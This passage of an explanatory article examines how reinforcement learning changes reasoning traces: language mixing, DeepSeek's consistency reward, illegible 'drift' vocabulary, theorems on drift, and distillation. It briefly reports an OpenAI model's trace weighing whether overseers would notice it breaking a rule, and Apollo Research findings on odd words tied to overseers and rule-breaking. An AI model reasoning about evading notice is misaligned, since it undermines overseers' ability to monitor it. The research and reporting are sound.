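Wang and colleagues then restricted the logic-puzzle traces to particular scripts. For Hindi questions, forcing the model to reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted models. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese questions also rose with Latin or Chinese characters, while accuracy on English, French and Chinese questions was highest in their own scripts. These results are strong evidence that the choice of language matters. But allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them, which counts against the idea that combining languages has a special benefit.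 A model that switches from Hindi to English may do better because English works better for it, in which case it would do better still by starting in English.

The models' internal activity suggests the same thing. Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which shows the token a network would produce if its calculation stopped at a given layer. For Hindi questions, the 70-billion-parameter model's middle layers mostly produced Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its traces. Since both changed with difficulty, this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

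Reinforcement learning can go beyond occasional mixing and switch a model's reasoning almost entirely to another language. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics questions in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its traces on the test questions fell from 83% before training to 0.3% afterwards, when almost everything was in English. Most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. Over the whole run, accuracy increased from 53.8% to 70.9%.

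Training in Thai improved the same model by almost as much, 16.3 points, while 84% of its words remained Thai. A Qwen model did the opposite and switched to English on Thai questions but not on Ukrainian ones. So a model can improve a lot without switching languages, and a language's share of the training data doesn't fully predict when a switch will happen. Difficulty also seems to matter. After 2,000 steps on school mathematics, 94% of a Qwen model's words were still Korean, compared with only 14.5% when the training also included harder problems. Harder problems presumably widen the gap between what the model can solve in Korean and in English. When an attempt happens to use English and succeeds, GRPO reinforces English.

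Pretraining data probably determines which languages a model mixes, while differences in accuracy between those languages help determine how far the mixing spreads. The lack of a penalty allows the mixing to spread, but that alone would explain only why a harmless habit survives, not why mixing increased steadily in these experiments.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek dealt with the problem in R1 by paying for consistency. It added a third reward to those for accuracy and format:

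language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If 40 of a trace's 1,000 words are in another language, its language reward is 0.96 instead of 1. This penalty is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Mixing at that level still increases the average total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than four percentage points.

The language reward has a larger effect when the attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong, because it is then the only reward that varies within the group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small in these cases, so even slight differences in language reward produce large advantages. If all 16 attempts are correct, and six earn 0.96 for language while the other ten earn 1, the six mixed attempts get an advantage of −1.29 and the others get +0.77. The formula therefore strongly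 discourages mixing on very easy and very hard questions, but allows it on questions where mixing makes a real difference.

To measure the reward's effect on performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1's data, with and without it. The traces became steadily less consistent in language without the reward but stayed consistent with it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward left results in mathematics comparable and slightly reduced those in coding. Later papers, including those by Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, cite this decline as a sign that mixing helps R1 reason. This is weak evidence because the test used a much smaller model than R1 and found no clear loss in mathematics, where most other studies look for a benefit. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the decline because people found the output easier to read. It also removed mixed-language traces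 from the examples later used for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues still found mixing in R1, most of all with French questions.

Other experiments with such rewards have usually found only a modest loss of accuracy. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a consistency reward almost completely prevented the change from Ukrainian to English, but accuracy rose somewhat less than it did without the reward. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, ran the largest comparison, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. Correct answers earned a bonus for reasoning in English in some runs and in the language of the question in others. After 500 steps, the models that reasoned in English were ahead by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on languages they had trained on. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili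 than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German, and for one small model it was at least 10 points on easy mathematics.

These models had time to practise reasoning in the required language, whereas Li and colleagues imposed Chinese on a model that had already been trained. Some of the 5.6 points lost on MATH500 may therefore reflect a lack of practice. But Dobler and colleagues only compared models that kept to one language, and included none that were free to mix. They also had to leave out languages that a model used in fewer than 2.5% of its traces before training, because a reward cannot strengthen a behaviour that almost never appears. The language of reasoning is thus a clear case of reinforcement learning selecting from what a model could already do.

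### Bilingual speakers and two cultures

Linguists call it code-switching when people mix languages. Lin and Jurgens, summarising the research, write that bilingual people switch languages to quote someone in the original, to repeat a point for emphasis, to express an ethnic or linguistic identity, and to make up for weaker command of one language. Li and colleagues add that a second language can supply a missing or more precise word, and that switching may free up attention for the task.

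Several of these uses have close parallels in traces. Lin and Jurgens found that models often quote part of the question in its original language and then reason about it in a language they handle better, much as people fall back on their stronger language. The word "undefined" in the polar coordinates example works like a borrowed technical term in a bilingual engineer's speech.

People's social reasons for switching languages, such as expressing an identity or suiting a listener, have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement training, because a check on the final answer doesn't reward them. Models can also combine languages that few people would combine. In the first collection of traces, questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese. Lin and Jurgens had expected models to combine languages that are related or spoken in neighbouring places, as people tend to.

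Models are also unlikely to be simply copying the way bilingual people talk. Li and colleagues point out that code-switching is far more common in speech than in writing, so pretraining data contains relatively little of it. There is some, however, and Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 14.8% of Chinese problems before any further training. Mixing is therefore an old behaviour that becomes more frequent, if "old" means that the base model would produce it within the number of attempts used in training.

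A model pretrained on Chinese and English has learned from both traditions at once, whereas a child's brain, as Dennett put it, becomes a Japanese or an English one. When the model mixes the two languages, it is mostly recombining what it learned. The words keep their public meanings, people teach the mathematical methods in both languages, and someone who knows both can follow the result.

The model drops the convention of keeping to a language that the reader understands. That convention is also part of culture, and people learn it from listeners who look puzzled or ask them to repeat themselves. Dennett's lone questioner did not need it, because the only listener already understood every word. A model under reinforcement learning is in a similar position, because only the model uses the words of its trace, and it can process both languages. Mixing languages therefore departs from the customs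 of conversation but still relies on a shared vocabulary. Using words with invented or altered meanings would be a more serious departure, because knowing both languages would no longer be enough to understand them.

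## Reasoning traces that drift away from ordinary language

Some reasoning traces depart from ordinary language in ways other than mixing languages. The mildest is shorthand, which leaves out words that a reader can supply. For the pencil problem, a model might write "7 bx × 12 = 84, −15, 69", as a person might in private notes.

Words can also keep their usual spelling but change their meaning. In a trace published by OpenAI, an experimental model considers whether anyone would notice if it broke a rule against writing code, and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A vantage is normally a place with a good view, but here, judging only from the surrounding text, the word seems to mean something like the record of the conversation.

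Some text in reasoning traces is almost impossible to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published part of a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains the lines "But forging above ' "." and "Ear illusions." shortly before "Now final code steps". METR described this as occasional, and much of GPT-5's reasoning is terse but readable.

Researchers call all of these "language drift." The boundaries between them depend partly on the reader, since apparent nonsense may be shorthand that nobody has decoded yet.

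### A disputed measurement of illegible traces

Arun Jose's widely cited *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examines unreadable traces. According to Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), Jose found nonsensical passages in otherwise valid traces, and removing them considerably lowered accuracy. This would suggest that the models were using text that people can't read.

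Jose had run DeepSeek-R1 through an outside company that hosts open models, and the results depended heavily on the host. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 test using Jose's code and a different host. In both versions, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility:

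| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On the questions with the least readable traces in the original run, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. A faulty setup, rather than reinforcement learning, therefore probably caused most of R1's gibberish.

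In a reply to the post, Jose called the criticism "pretty convincing" and agreed that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. He also said that GPT-4o had given high scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limitations of AI judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible traces in open models.

Jose still finds the evidence that models get some use out of illegible text interesting. He notes that it could help a model even if readable text would help more. The removal test is weak evidence for this, because cutting any passage leaves the model with a damaged trace to continue from. The evidence would be stronger if cutting readable passages of the same length did less harm.

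### Odd words in OpenAI's models

The evidence of unusual vocabulary in OpenAI's models is stronger, because it includes word counts as well as examples. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" were far more common in traces than in web text. A commenter on the blog post *The unintelligibility is ours* said that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent. The odd words were also more common on GPQA questions than in tests for deception, so the models did not use them only when they might have something to hide.

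Some of the words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with rule-breaking. Others, like "illusions", changed meaning from one use to the next and appeared in obscure phrases such as "disclaim illusions". Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, discussed this vocabulary in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about the interview, Schoen estimates that the words are close to their English meanings about a third of the time, and he can't tell what they mean the rest of the time. He thinks "craft" marks the move from private reasoning to the message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final".

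A reader could learn a word like "craft" as they would learn slang, but not "illusions" if it has no regular use.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused the strangest passages. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a contributor to the Apollo study distinguishes two stages in the training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Training for capability produced new words and new meanings. Extreme repetition, such as "disclaim disclaim", seems to have come almost entirely from later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the traces. If so, the safety training made the traces less readable.

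Others in the discussion reply that no other company's models write anything as strange as o3. They describe traces from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers as much closer to ordinary English, even when the models are more capable than o3. But outsiders rarely know whether a company trained its traces to be readable, so this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does without such training. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max share some of o3's odd words, but this may be because they share its base model or because OpenAI trained them on its traces. If so, the three models could be a single case of drift.

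Newer models have produced further examples. Sullivan and Koller report that Panfilov and colleagues (2026) extracted hidden traces from several companies' models and found text that people could not read. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, as quoted in the discussion, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words in this language mixing often made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

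### A definition and two theorems

Sullivan and Koller, who work at Saarland University in Germany, asked whether reinforcement on checkable answers is enough to cause drift. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over questions *x* of D_KL(P_human(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

P_human is the probability that a person would write a particular trace and answer to a question. Nobody can calculate it, but it is useful in proofs. Drift is zero if the model writes everything exactly as often as people do. It rises as the model assigns less probability to things people write.

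Suppose that people solve the pencil problem in sentences 99% of the time and in a private code 1% of the time, and always reach 69. If a model does the opposite, its drift is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5

If the model writes sentences only once in a million attempts, its drift is about 13.6. As that probability approaches zero, the drift grows without limit, while the reward stays at 1 because every attempt still ends in 69.

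In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement on final answers permits unlimited drift. Their proof starts with any model and gradually replaces it with one that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. During this replacement, the drift goes to infinity and the expected reward never falls.

The proof counts any sequence of models as a training run if the reward never falls, even if no real training procedure would produce it. The theorem therefore shows that the reward does not prevent drift but, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, it does not show that drift will happen.

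Their second theorem says that supervised fine-tuning can cause only a limited amount of drift, because its loss covers the whole trace. Suppose that 90% of the training examples for the pencil problem are in sentences, and treat each style as a single response. If the model's average loss starts at 1 and never rises, the probability *s* that it gives to sentences has to satisfy

0.9 × (−ln *s*) ≤ 1

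so *s* cannot fall below about 0.33.

The limit depends on what share of the examples are in sentences. If only 1% are, then by the same calculation *s* can be as low as e⁻¹⁰⁰, which allows a drift of about 99. A limit that high would not keep traces readable, so the theorem is compatible with the claim that fine-tuning made o3's traces more repetitive.

### Whether limiting drift limits reward

According to the third theorem, any limit on drift can be loosened enough to allow a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep traces close to human language without giving up some performance.

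The proof compares each model with a perfect policy, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, to which the perfect policy assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. The best model within any finite limit on drift must therefore be imperfect. Mixing in a little of the perfect policy would increase that model's reward, so the mixture must exceed the limit, or the original would not have been the best model within it.

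The proof is valid, but it doesn't require any unusual language. Suppose that people get the pencil problem wrong 5% of the time. A model writes correct and incorrect solutions exactly as people do, but it is wrong only 1% of the time. Its drift is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.04

If a model is wrong once in a million attempts, its drift is about 0.49. Drift goes to infinity as the error rate goes to zero, even though every trace still reads as if a person had written it.

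Sullivan and Koller accept that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they say this is still drift. Their example is a task that people struggle to solve. If a model kept writing people's mistaken traces but followed them with correct answers, the traces could no longer mean what they appear to mean.

This describes that model fairly, but another model could solve the task with a correct argument in plain English. That model's drift would also be high, because few people would have written the argument. Drift is defined as distance from everything people tend to write, including their mistakes, so the theorem does not show that readable traces reduce performance.

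The definition can also miss real gibberish. A model that writes like a person in 99% of its traces and produces nonsense in the other 1% has a drift of only about 0.01.

Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally. They suggest it may explain why DeepSeek's language-consistency reward reduced performance, but the reduction was slight.

### Tests on three small models

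The theorems don't predict when drift will occur, but Sullivan and Koller propose that it happens when a model learns new skills. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so a task that mostly requires selecting existing behaviour should cause little drift. When a model has to discover a new way of working, its wording may change too, because nothing in the reward prevents that.

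They trained three base models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and the DAPO reinforcement learning algorithm in others. After searching for good settings, they ran each method five times per model with different random seeds.

To measure readability, they adapted a test from earlier work, including *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then tried to guess the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second version, the guesses came from the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

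| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement | After fine-tuning | Difference for outside readers | Difference for other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns give areas between curves, not percentages. Negative numbers mean that traces were less readable after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. The results for outside readers were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of the models with about the same accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

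Before training, the base models often went on to write new questions after answering, so scoring only the last answer would mark them wrong. The table therefore counts a correct first answer too. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement under the last-answer rule came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller therefore classify its training as selection. They classify Llama's and Gemma's training as the discovery of new behaviour because those models' accuracy rose roughly three- or fourfold.

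The pattern fits their hypothesis, but the only model that already did well was also the largest and the only Qwen model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of task novelty from that of model family or size. Training a single model on easier and harder tasks would be a better test.

Llama also probably didn't learn anything very new. It could already solve 8% of the problems, and training sampled at least 64 attempts at each question, so it could probably have produced many of the rewarded solutions from the start. Excluding gains from learning to stop, Qwen, which drifted the least, improved the most, by 18 percentage points, compared with 15 for Llama and 9 for Gemma.

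The readability test can also favor traces for reasons other than clarity. A trace that states its result and then repeats it in a closing sentence reveals the answer earlier than one that ends with the calculation, even if both are equally clear. Fine-tuned traces may also be easier for the small readers because they imitate a familiar style of worked solution.

The drift in the published examples is fairly mild. One problem asks what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100. After reinforcement learning, Llama writes "The cost of the dog is $100" and subtracts the discount to get the correct answer of $70. In another trace, it writes "2 - 25 = 23", which is wrong as written but gives the right number. Gemma adds Lily's friend count of 50 to itself, calls the resulting 100 Lily's total, and then adds 20 to get the correct combined total for Lily and Amy. All of these traces earn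 full reward, like the pencil solution with two mistakes that cancel out. A person can still follow them, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they are far more readable than the GPT-5 example. Some may just be a weak model's mistakes.

The models' answers depended on their traces. When Sullivan and Koller swapped in a trace of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell by about 0.59 to 0.69 on average in the reinforcement-trained Llama runs. But a trace from another problem also contains different numbers, so the drop does not show that the unusual wording mattered.

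### Runs that drift in different directions

Llama models from separate reinforcement learning runs were less able to read each other's traces than Llama models from separate fine-tuning runs, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that each reinforcement learning run produced a different way of writing, even though the runs for each family started from the same model and used the same problems.

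This is plausible, because fine-tuning teaches every run to imitate the same examples, while rewarding the final answer does not push runs towards a common style. But a reinforcement-trained model might also be worse at guessing answers from fragments of any text. If each run had its own dialect, it should read its own traces better than other runs' traces, after allowing for how well it reads ordinary solutions. Sullivan and Koller did not make that comparison.

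If traces became unreadable, investigators would lose useful evidence. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to exploit a clue, its trace almost always showed that it had used the clue.

### What might cause drift

Drift could have several causes, and they predict different results:

| Possible cause | Without pressure for short traces | With the odd passages deleted | With the odd passages put into plain words |
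|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for brevity | Wording becomes fuller | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but traces get longer |
| Noise that the reward does not punish | Wording stays odd | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| A useful private notation | Wording stays odd | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the notation works better than plain words |

Brevity is the easiest cause to understand. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) that models could use shorthand to work faster, like a person taking notes. Developers can encourage this by penalising long traces. But brevity is a poor explanation for "disclaim disclaim", which uses more tokens than it needs.

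Brevity doesn't seem to explain Sullivan and Koller's results either. On a problem about shoes for three children, the fine-tuned Llama writes "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs". The reinforcement-trained one writes a long sentence with the same meaning, repeating "John's 3 children".

Useless words could spread in the same way as language mixing. An odd word that happens to appear in successful attempts is reinforced along with them even if it does nothing, and different training runs would reinforce different words. Chance alone is unlikely to make a word thousands of times more frequent, but this could happen if the word kept appearing alongside steps that do help.

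Some of the odd words, such as "craft", have consistent uses, which gives some support to the idea that they form a useful notation. Sullivan and Koller also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that models could still read but people could not. This shows that models don't need human-readable text, but not that reinforcement learning leads them to invent a better notation. Schoen's estimate that the odd words are unclear two-thirds of the time is some evidence against the idea, although words that are unclear to people may still carry information for the model.

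The cause may also change during training. A commenter on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that gibberish may first appear by accident and that models may later learn to use it. Depending on when they test, researchers might then find that a model ignores its gibberish, that plain text works just as well, or that the model needs the gibberish. To check this, they would have to repeat the deletion and replacement tests at several points in one training run and make the same changes to ordinary passages for comparison.

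## How human style is restored and reasoning passes from model to model

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but people struggled to read its traces, so DeepSeek designed R1 to reason in a more human style. The company went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model it had used for R1-Zero, and trained it to imitate edited versions of R1-Zero's traces before starting reinforcement learning again.

### Editing the traces

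*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company prepared these examples:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of problems.
2. DeepSeek kept traces with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. A language model used those rewrites as examples and rewrote more traces in the same way. DeepSeek also told its chat model, V3, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.
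5. People checked the model's versions.
6. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.

DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that started with an effort to understand the problem and then included reflection and checking. For easy sums, DeepSeek had V3 write new traces, following a sample that begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4."

R1-Zero tended to say "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 says "I" more often. DeepSeek made this change mainly for its product, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", not a human-like intelligence that the model acquired by itself.

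R1's writing style is therefore poor evidence of how reinforcement learning makes a model write. The thoughtful-sounding "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" comes from one of the examples that DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate. Later rewards also affected the wording. Besides the reward for consistent language, the last stage of training included a safety reward that covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

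Some of the conversational voice was present before the editing. R1-Zero's "aha moment" already contains both "I" and "we", and the model used more reflective words as training went on, without any edited examples. Rechecking is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning than personality is, and R1-Zero is a better model than R1 for studying its effects.

### Skills passed on through text

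DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base twice on the way to R1. After the edited traces and a round of reinforcement learning, it had the resulting model write about 600,000 new reasoning traces. It kept only correct ones and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set, again from the beginning. The scores at each stage, in percent, were:

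| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base imitates edited traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base imitates the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
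| R1 | Reinforcement on Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of its training, so training the same base model on a few thousand edited traces brought it most of the way to R1-Zero's final score. Dev3 was trained from the base model by imitation alone, yet it matched R1-Zero, which had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The last stage added only 1.7 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. Reinforcement learning had strengthened the habits in earlier models, but R1 itself got most of its AIME performance by imitating their outputs.

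Editing the traces may have removed some of the model's ability. R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the raw traces may have had potential beyond human ways of thinking. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's losses to the small number of examples, but that can't explain why R1 still scored lower after 800,000. However, R1 also had to learn many other tasks, and it did much better than R1-Zero at programming. To measure the effect of editing, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same traces, one on the raw versions and the other on the edited versions.

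### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Dev2 had generated most of the reasoning in these examples, and R1 was trained on them too, so the smaller models were not, strictly speaking, distilled from R1, though people usually describe them that way.

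The smallest distilled model scored 28.9% on the AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger chat model. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while a distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6%. The distilled version also did better in science (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%). For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning worked better than direct reinforcement learning and took less computing power, though the stronger model had to be trained first.

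### Structure and content

A trace contains particular calculations, stock phrases such as "wait", and an overall order in which the model tries something, checks it and changes course. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which of these a student model needs. (They are not the team that studied language mixing.) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

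| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

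Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their results clearly support the point about structure, since shuffling the steps eliminated the whole benefit. But content had more than a minimal effect. Training on undamaged traces raised the average score by 9.6 points, while training on traces with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, a third less. Replacing 70% of the digits removed almost half the benefit, and replacing all of them ruined the model's performance.

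Student models also picked up phrases without the reasoning habits that normally go with them. After training on shuffled traces, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as the original model, but its average score was lower.

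Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on short, tidy solutions from a public mathematics collection, and its AIME score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. Training it on the long traces instead raised the score to 40.0%. This helps explain why distillation works so well, since the traces can include the failed attempts and checks that published solutions usually leave out.

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most reflections in reasoning traces, where a model checks its work, leave its answer unchanged. To test whether reflections were still useful for training, the researchers cut traces off after different numbers of them and trained student models on the results. Students trained on more reflections scored higher and wrote longer responses. This suggests that a habit can be worth copying even if most instances look redundant, though the experiment doesn't show exactly what the students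 gained.

### How few examples are enough

Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 17,000 traces from R1, which raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. It did about as well when they updated fewer than 5% of its parameters. An early version of *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on only 817 carefully chosen examples. Another group used 1,000 traces to train the same Qwen model that Li and colleagues had used. When the model was about to stop, they could add "Wait" to make it continue, and it often corrected a mistake.

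A model can't learn much mathematics from 817 solutions. *LIMO* proposes that the model already has the knowledge from pretraining and that the examples show it how to use that knowledge. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model did about as well on olympiad problems in one attempt as the original did when scored on the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the same kind of training. A small set of examples thus seems to work mainly by selecting reasoning the model can already produce, as much reinforcement learning does. Larger sets may teach more, since Yue and colleagues found that distillation from R1 let a small model solve problems its base model could not solve in many attempts.

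These results also make a small training set weaker evidence that a model learned little from other models. The students trained on few examples, but their teachers had needed long training, and the students' pretraining data may already have contained model-written solutions.

### Model-written text in pretraining data

Li and colleagues took their R1 traces from a public collection online. Once such text is on the web, a later base model can learn from it during pretraining, even if no one decides to distil one model into another.

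*DeepSeek-R1* says that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek added no synthetic data (text a model generates for training). But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot check either statement because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

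This affects how much credit reinforcement learning deserves. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that training can move a right answer to the top if it is already among the base model's 15 or so most likely guesses. V3-Base's guesses were good, and other models' answers may be part of the reason.

The model-written pages in V3-Base's training data are less likely to explain R1-Zero's habit of rechecking. That data ended in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. The pages must therefore have come mostly from ordinary chat models, which seldom backtrack. Li and colleagues found, for example, that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used words like "wait" a rounded average of 0.00 or 0.01 times per response on four mathematics benchmarks. V3-Base could have learned correct working from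 such answers, but probably not much backtracking.

DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model that has never seen a reasoning model's traces. But Qwen2-Math-7B may have trained on solutions written by chat models, and higher accuracy doesn't show that it developed the same habits as R1-Zero.

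Base models trained since then have had far more model-written text available. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. They scored the pages with automatic detectors and corrected for detection errors with a statistical model, based partly on how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At those rates, the share would have been roughly 9% in July 2024, when V3-Base's data ended.

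The share of AI text in a training set could be quite different. Developers lower it by filtering out many pages and including older ones, and some raise it by adding synthetic data. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on only 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, against 27.5% for the least connected, so a developer who favours prominent sites would collect less of it. The estimates also count human writing that a model only edited, and they don't show how much of the text contains reasoning. Even a small share could matter, though, if it included many worked solutions with visible backtracking.

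### Why inheritance from humans is hard to establish

Researchers often treat a base model's behavior before reinforcement learning as a sign of what it learned from people. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to MATH500 problems. At that rate, self-reflection would appear about three times in a batch of 512 attempts, the batch size used for R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning could easily select it. The measurement does not show who wrote the text that the model learned it from.

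Suppose a reasoning model solves the pencil problem in 2025, writes that 82 looks wrong, and corrects itself. Someone posts the trace, and a base model trained in 2026 learns to make the same kind of remark. The habit counts as old by the test of what the base model could already produce before its own reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning in the earlier model may still explain how often the habit appears, or in unusual cases why it exists at all. The earlier model also learned from text that people wrote, so the habit may have come originally from human writing.

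Similar habits in two recent models are also weaker evidence than they appear. If both write "wait" at the same point in a problem, reinforcement learning may have led each to this useful habit separately, or both may have copied it from the same reasoning traces. A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain one model only on text from before 2022 and another on recent text, then train both with the same reinforcement learning. The results would still need careful interpretation, because recent text differs in other ways and may contain more worked mathematics.

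### Copying, variation and selection

Memes evolve if people copy them, if the copies vary, and if some versions spread more than others. Reasoning habits passed between models meet all three conditions:

- **Copying:** A student model learns to predict the teacher's trace token by token. The same traces can teach Qwen and Llama models with different internal numbers, because the text is all that has to pass between them.
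- **Variation:** Models choose tokens partly at random, so their attempts at a problem differ. Annotators and other models then rewrite the traces, and students imitate them imperfectly.
- **Selection:** DeepSeek kept traces that were correct and readable. On the open web, people choose which outputs to post, and developers choose which pages to train on.

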